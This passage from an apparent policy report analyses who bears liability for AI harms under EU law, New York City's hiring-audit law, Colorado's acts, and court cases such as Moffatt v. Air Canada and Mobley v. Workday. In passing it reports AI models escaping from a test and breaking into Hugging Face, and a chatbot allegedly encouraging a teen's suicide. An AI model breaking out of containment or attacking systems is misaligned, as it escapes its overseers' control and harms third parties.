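| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

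Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the delay, partly because adoption took several steps. The European Parliament (2026) voted on 16 June, and the Council of member states approved the text on 29 June. The regulation's official date is 8 July, when the two institutions signed it. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late. A harmonised standard turns a general requirement, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into something engineers can test, and regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the law. In the omnibus's preamble, lawmakers acknowledged that late standards and the slow appointment of national regulators had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing. Until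 the standards exist, the Lisbon bank can't write them into a contract.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that a later deadline does not fix.

The delay also matters because the Act exempts older systems. If the vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its loan assistant before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that type afterwards, and the high-risk rules won't apply to the vendor or its customers until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and leave the design alone. Few AI products stay the same for long, so how long the exemption lasts will often depend on whether regulators treat a switch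 to a newer model as a significant change.

Enforcement against developers was not delayed. The Commission can now demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. A withdrawal would cut off European firms that rely on the model, so a prudent buyer might check a developer's standing with the Commission before building its systems around one product.

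### Liability for defective products

The AI Act's fines do not compensate victims. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), provides compensation for some kinds of harm. It imposes strict liability, so victims have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that anybody was careless. It covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

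Only individuals, not companies, can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone does not count, so someone whom the Lisbon bank wrongly refuses a loan has no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent harms people, but not if it loses their money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its agent's losses with the client.

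A medical example shows whom a victim can sue. Suppose an American company sells an app that calculates insulin doses, using another American company's model. A German firm imports the app, and nurses at a hospital in Munich use it. If a wrong dose injures a patient, she can sue the app's maker. She can also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the app defective, because the model is a component. Since both companies are outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there were neither, she could sue a firm in the EU that stores and ships the product. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable if they can't name a responsible firm in time. She can claim the full amount from any liable firm, which can then try to recover a share from the others.

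The hospital is not on this list, because it did not make, import or sell the app. It would become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the app outside the original maker's control. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that the old directive did not cover a hospital in Besançon that had merely used a faulty heated mattress, which burned a patient during surgery, though national law could still make the hospital pay.

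The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
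- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

An importer can owe full damages for a model that it can't inspect, and it may lack the records to rebut a presumption. It therefore has good reason to insist on test results and a promise of reimbursement before it signs a contract, and to refuse suppliers that won't provide them. Importers are the closest match in EU law to the liable firms in the earlier example, although an importer with few assets has less to lose than the damages it could owe. A foreign company can also sell software online without an importer. The AI Act partly fills that gap, because foreign providers of high-risk systems will have to appoint an authorised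 representative in the EU.

Software makers can also be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates while they still control the product (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Victims will no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it is not yet clear how many of the 27 will do so on time. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. In a state that misses the deadline, victims generally can't use the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

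### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered deployers. Proposed in 2022, it dealt with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a victim showed that a deployer had ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data, a court could have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output. The proposal also covered any kind of loss that national law compensates, which might have helped the rejected loan applicant.

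In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against deployers now depend mainly on each country's own law.

Calls for new rules returned in October 2026, after several incidents involving AI agents. Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether to bring liability rules back. A Green member mocked the idea that such rules threaten innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

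The old proposal would probably have done little to change what developers build, because a deployer could have avoided the presumption by following the vendor's instructions, even if the underlying model was poor.

### Which rules could make a buyer refuse

Importers and public bodies have the clearest legal grounds for refusing an AI system. *Article 23*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an importer to verify that a high-risk system complies with the Act before placing it on the market. A ministry has to reject a system that is not in the database. Both act as bouncers in Kraakman's sense, since they mostly check paperwork. But for most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, so importers and ministries may learn little about safety from the paperwork.

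The Lisbon bank's duty to suspend use is weaker, because it applies only once the bank has bought the assistant and noticed a problem. The duty also concerns the risks of the bank's own use, so it is unclear whether the bank must switch off its loan assistant if it reads that the developer's models escaped from a test. Still, a sudden suspension would be expensive for a bank with few human credit officers left, which gives it a commercial reason to avoid unreliable suppliers.

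A bank also has a reason to refuse a general-purpose product whose supplier forbids high-risk uses. If the bank used the product for a high-risk purpose anyway, it would take on a provider's duties without the supplier's help. Avoiding such products pushes the bank towards specialist vendors, but those vendors may use the same model.

The remaining duties in Article 26 regulate how AI systems are used. Whoever made the model, the bank can satisfy them by training staff, checking data, keeping logs and informing applicants. The assessment of fundamental rights might lead the bank to choose another product, but it can also file the assessment and go ahead with the same one.

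Lawmakers deliberately separated the buyer's duties from the seller's in the new ban on sexual images. If an image generator foreseeably produces such material, a provider may not sell it without reasonable safeguards. But according to the omnibus's preamble, a deployer may still use a generator sold in breach of this rule for lawful purposes, such as making pictures of shoes for an advertisement.

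Member states may be able to require more of buyers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, so national authorities can examine a system more rigorously before they use it. But the EU has fully harmonised the duties of providers of high-risk systems, which limits what a member state can add. On this view, Portugal, for example, has more freedom to regulate its own ministries' purchases than the foreign companies that supply them.

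The deployer's duties do not cover how a developer trains its models or whether it contains them during tests. Due diligence laws, such as the EU's supply-chain directive, deal with investigating a supplier's conduct. The AI Act addresses alignment through its duties on developers of models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce dangers that include losing control of a model. The Commission enforces those duties itself. If Chile copied only Article 26, it would get better record-keeping and human oversight from its banks, but no comparable power over the developer.

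### Duties without evidence

Reed and colleagues object that firms using AI are responsible for risks they can neither understand nor control. This objection applies most strongly to the duty to suspend. The Lisbon bank has to recognise when the assistant is dangerous even though staff are using it properly. The best evidence may be in the developer's test results, which the vendor might not have seen either.

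One reply is that the Act requires less of the bank than this suggests. The bank is responsible for input data and logs only to the extent that it controls them, and it doesn't have to certify the model. The vendor has to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and the oversight it needs. If those instructions are misleading, the vendor has breached its own duties, and the bank can cite the instructions in its defence.

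The bank also has a record of who received loans, which the developer lacks. Under the omnibus, deployers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when nothing else would work and strict safeguards are in place. The bank could then check whether the assistant rejects similar applicants from one group more often, without seeing inside the model. This answers the objection fairly well for discrimination, but much less well for rare failures or hidden instructions, which might never appear in the bank's records. The omnibus makes clear that the bank has no obligation to run such a check.

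The new duties to share information are a less complete answer. They help vendors, and deployers that have become providers, but an ordinary deployer still has no direct right to the developer's documents. Trade secrets limit what anyone receives. The omnibus also relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Firms now only have to take measures to support staff learning, although the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

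Contracts could cover some of what the law leaves out. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The Lisbon bank could adapt these terms for its own negotiations, but the vendor would not have to accept them.

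## American laws on firms that use AI: New York City and Colorado

The EU's duties on firms that use high-risk AI have not started, so nobody can yet observe how those firms respond. New York City has regulated employers that use AI in hiring since July 2023. Most of these employers lease their tools from vendors, but the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere, as Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, so the law puts duties only on employers. Several research teams have since looked for signs that employers obey it and found few.

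### What an employer must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give the people it assesses a notice listing the qualifications and characteristics that the tool measures. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer must offer one only if another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

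The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs at a bank in Manhattan, and the bank's tool advances 100 of the men and 66 of the women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 44% for women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, or 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88. If a tool only scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Black women.

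US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum ratio. If the tool had advanced only 54 women, the ratio would have been 0.72, and the bank could have published that figure and kept using the tool. But other discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the figure in court.

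An employer that breaks the city's law risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, the top daily penalty for a single violation over 365 days. The law gave applicants no new right to sue.

### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

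To measure compliance, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to act as job seekers. After an hour of training, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked everything the students found, and the non-profit Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

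The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Results were similar among the 267 employers that had a job open in New York at the time, with 14 reports and 12 notices. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

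The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment, so the 95% figure doesn't show how many employers broke it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

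Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the firm can tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible explanations:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is keeping the result private to reduce its legal risk.
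- It has an audit and notifies applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. That simple change would remove much of the uncertainty. It is probably also the most useful lesson from New York for other governments that want to regulate deployers, because a buyer can change its account of how it uses a product much more easily than it can change the product. Wright and colleagues also suggest that employers file their reports in a common repository.

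### Why the published results look good

The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several of the auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer with a poor result has a financial reason to keep it private. Publishing it could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's penalty. Wright and colleagues identified one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not respond to their questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

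The results look less favourable in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study of all 116 audits that the researchers could find up to November 2024. Employers had published some of these together in a single report. Just over half of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue.

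They also showed that a good ratio can mean little when some applicants don't state their sex or race, which happened in 83% of the audits. Suppose another 50 people applied to the Manhattan bank without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would fall to 66 out of 200, or 33%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.88 to 0.66. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.16. Using extreme assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

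The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer's report may reveal very little about its own hiring.

### What the city's enforcers missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted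 the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the check did not cover employers that had published nothing. This gave firms another reason not to publish.

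The department otherwise relied on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a working hotline would have had limited value, because rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool assessed them or whether the law covers that tool. Wright and colleagues believed that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

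The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits under the law, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, to check that employers renew their audits every year and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for unreported violations, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

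### Did vendors change their tools?

There is little evidence that employers demanded fairer tools from their vendors, which could still have made the law work. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, but found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a different result came from a better tool or from different applicants.

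Some vendors published audits of their own products although the law did not require them to, which suggests that customers were at least asking for audits. But auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. The employer and its auditor usually have no direct access to the vendor's model or training data, so an employer that wants to obey the law depends on the vendor, which has no duty to help.

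One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This is the opposite of the Brussels effect, because the employer found it cheaper to make an exception for New York than to change its practice everywhere. The vendor lost only a small part of its business.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined 156 employers that all used hiring algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants by how they play games. It found evidence of adverse impact by race. The study did not test the effects of New York's law, but it shows that one vendor's decision can affect many employers, so a more effective rule could reach all of them by changing what the vendor does.

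The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer, partly because employers had no duty to stop using a biased tool. In the earlier example of 200 firms that share a flawed model, each firm paid for the harm and so would pay for a fix. But a New York employer faces the same city penalty for not publishing audit results whether or not its tool is biased, so the penalty gives it no reason to pay more for a fair one.

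### Colorado's two acts

Colorado first chose to require developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed this duty into law as Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). A Denver bank that found its loan assistant rejecting too many applicants from one group would have had to do more than publish the figure.

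The act never took effect. Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old duties were due to start. From 1 January 2027, the new law applies to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Documentation, disclosure and review |
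| **Risk management** | Deployers run a risk programme and assess each system's impact | No such duty |
| **Notice** | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
| **Explanation** | Main reasons for an unfavourable decision | Within 30 days, the tool's role in an unfavourable decision; more on request |
| **Human review** | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
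| **Fault** | No special rule for dividing it | Courts divide it by each firm's contribution |
| **Contracts** | No special rule | A firm can't make the other side pay for its own discrimination |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |

The new act defines human review strictly. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the tool's output. But the Denver bank can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, and it will probably argue that a review is unreasonable most often for small loans, where a loan officer's time costs more than the bank would earn.

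The new act also helps buyers get information. A developer must describe its tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data. It must also tell customers about significant updates and tell them if it withholds information they need for their own disclosures. But "developer" mainly means the vendor of the loan assistant. The company that trained the underlying model has these duties only if it designed or marketed the model for such decisions. A general chatbot also falls outside the act if nobody markets or sets it up for these decisions and its terms of use forbid them. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception.

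Many deployers have lighter duties. Banks can often rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires, and hospitals are largely exempt except when hiring staff. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that these accommodations were absent or less developed in the 2024 act. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming enforcement would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

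### Who pays for discrimination

SB 26-189 does not let applicants sue over a missing notice or explanation, but they can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. In those cases, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did wrong.

Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor of the loan assistant and 40% to the Denver bank, so the vendor owes $60,000 and the bank $40,000. Unlike a liable firm under the EU's product liability rules, the bank does not have to pay a bankrupt vendor's share unless existing law already requires it. Under Colorado's law, the vendor owes nothing if the bank used the assistant in a way the vendor neither intended nor agreed to, which gives vendors a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly.

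Vendors often use their standard terms to shift risk to customers, but in Colorado a clause that makes the bank pay for the vendor's own discrimination will be void, as will one that makes the vendor pay for the bank's. Both firms can still buy insurance. A vendor that complied with its documentation duties can also enforce a clause that makes the bank pay if the bank used the product for something the vendor never intended.

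This arrangement gives the vendor a direct reason to reduce bias, as long as victims can collect from it. It would work less well for a country whose courts can't reach the developer. In the example of the 200 firms, suppose courts always attribute half of the harm to a foreign developer that never pays. Each firm then owes 50,000 euros a year instead of 100,000. It no longer takes its own precautions, because they would cost 30,000 euros and save it only 25,000. It would pay at most 50,000 euros for a model without the flaw, instead of 80,000. The law would have to cover 100 firms instead of 63 for their combined offers to pay for the developer's 5 million euro fix. Victims would also lose half of their compensation. Chile might therefore do better to hold the bank liable for the whole amount and let it try to recover the developer's share.

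### The case against the 2024 act, and for it

Businesses objected mainly to the cost and breadth of the 2024 act's duties to manage risk and assess impact, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* (2026). Legislators began trying to revise the act almost as soon as Polis signed it, but for two years they could agree only to postpone it.

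On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the act. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. xAI also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes two further claims, that the act was too vague and that it illegally regulated companies outside Colorado. The last claim matters most for other states that want to influence out-of-state developers, because a court that accepted it could limit similar laws across the country.

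The federal government joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The government argued that a firm liable for unintended disparities will adjust its system to eliminate them, and so will treat people differently by race or sex.

Three weeks later Polis signed the replacement, which had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but businesses and legislators had wanted changes long before it was filed.

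New York's experience supports the duty that Colorado abandoned. A rejected applicant who receives a notice and an explanation learns about one decision, but bias often shows only across thousands. The bank and the vendor have records of those decisions, and a duty of care would have given them a reason to look for bias and correct it. The federal government's objection is also weaker than it appears, because a firm can often reduce a disparity without adjusting anyone's score by race. For example, an employer could drop a test that doesn't predict job performance.

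On the other hand, reasonable care is a vague standard for a small employer that cannot inspect its software. The replacement also leaves existing discrimination law in place, so a firm that gives every notice correctly can still lose a discrimination case.

The state may not be able to enforce the new act when it takes effect in January. The docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) page shows that on 27 April the court ordered the attorney general not to start any enforcement, including investigations, under the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finalises its rules to file that request, and the docket showed none by mid-November. Unless the court changes the order, firms that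 ignore the act in its first weeks may never face a state penalty for doing so.

### Proposals in Congress

The New York City and Colorado laws cover decisions about individuals, so neither would have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

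One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would probably include a break-in during testing. The act is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

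## Court rulings, contracts and insurance

Few places have a law like Colorado's that divides fault between the firm that uses an AI system and the firm that supplied it. Elsewhere, courts apply older law on negligence, discrimination, defective products and defamation. The developer can bear the loss if the victim sues it directly, or if the deployer pays the victim and then recovers the money from its supplier.

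### Firms that answer for their chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. Air Canada then refused a refund because its policy, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after the trip.

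In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had denied liability for the chatbot's answers, in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

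Air Canada was the only defendant. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the decision does not mention a supplier. Even if a supplier was at fault, few airlines would pay a lawyer to recover C$812.

A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A consumer association had sued Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, because the chatbot on its website made false claims about its doctors. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling is not final (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

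The association wanted the false claims to stop and did not ask for damages. A clinic can comply cheaply by switching the chatbot off. The vendor then loses a customer, so even a small case can put some pressure on it.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that companies should be liable for the mistakes of AI they use, just as they are for the mistakes of writers they hire. Otherwise, he says, they would have a reason to replace their staff with worse software. His argument explains why the victim should be able to collect from the deployer, but it doesn't settle whether the deployer should bear the whole loss afterwards.

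### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a Californian vendor. He received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) explains how the case has survived so far.

American discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but let the claim that its software put some groups at a disadvantage proceed. She reasoned that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. If employers delegate part of hiring to Workday, Workday can be liable as their agent.

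The theory is weakest on control, because an agent normally acts under the control of the person it serves, and employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, even an unused one. Employers keep that right because they can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a recommendation. Chang also argues that the theory rests on the statute and ordinary agency law, so it does not depend on the federal guidance about AI hiring tools that the government withdrew in January 2025.

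Chang would not extend this liability to a vendor that only supplies a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone. It is less clear whether a developer that supplies only the underlying general model would be liable. Its model may produce the score, but the vendor decides what to ask for and how to use the answer.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants nationwide aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

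On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also points out that applicants reported the same silence or rejection from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found Workday liable.

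Like employers that escape New York's audit rule, Workday argues that people make the real decision. Both buyer and seller therefore gain from describing the software as unimportant.

If the applicants win, Workday will pay them directly, and employers will not have to recover any money from it. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a large award would give the company a reason to change a product they all share. New York's small penalties on individual employers have not given it such a reason.

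### When the developer runs the chatbot itself

Responsibility is easier to trace when one company both builds an AI system and offers it to the public. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that one of the app's chatbots had encouraged him. She also sued the company's founders and Google, partly on the grounds that Google had supplied components for the app.

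On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge treated the app as a product, according to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026), so Garcia could argue that its design was defective. The ruling decided only that she could pursue the case.

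Fortune (2026) reported in January that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle this and similar lawsuits, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, so other developers learned little about what a safe design would have required.

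A German court has gone further with Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, a Munich publisher and its subsidiary found that an overview linked them to subscription scams. They emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information.

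On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat a list of specific claims about the two firms (LG München I, 2026). Each breach of the order can cost Google up to 250,000 euros. German law usually makes a search engine liable only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. But the court held that an overview is Google's own content because it combines its sources into statements that none of them contains (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court also rejected the argument that users can check the answer themselves. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

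By the time of the hearing, the overview for the same search had already changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google may therefore be able to obey such an order by correcting a few answers, without making the system more accurate. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of overviews. Courts would have to make errors expensive across many searches to reduce that figure.

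Other German courts have ruled similarly. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a case in which a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for the chatbot's false statement that an association had received government funding.

Courts elsewhere have been more lenient with developers. In China, a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, according to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that a chatbot is a service whose provider is liable only if it is at fault. It found that the company had given warnings and taken precautions against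 false answers, and that the student had shown no actual harm. A rule like this rewards reasonable safeguards, but it may also reward warnings, which cost a developer far less than a better model.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the case that comes closest to addressing harm that occurs before any sale. California sued on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. California can bring this case without involving any deployer because OpenAI is based there.

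### What the contract lets a deployer recover

When a victim collects from the deployer, the deployer's contract with the supplier usually determines how much of the loss the supplier bears. A disclaimer withdraws promises about quality, and a liability cap limits what the supplier will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular kind of claim. An audit right lets the customer inspect the supplier or its records.

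AI developers protect themselves well in their terms for consumers. The AI Downside reports that Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the previous six months' fees, whichever is greater, and that OpenAI provides its service "as is". Both companies exclude liability for indirect losses. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic. British and EU consumer law can override unfair terms of this kind, but businesses get much less protection.

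In 2025, both companies' standard business terms capped their liability at a year's fees. The terms also included indemnities for claims such as copyright infringement, but these would not help a bank whose model wrongly rejected applicants. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

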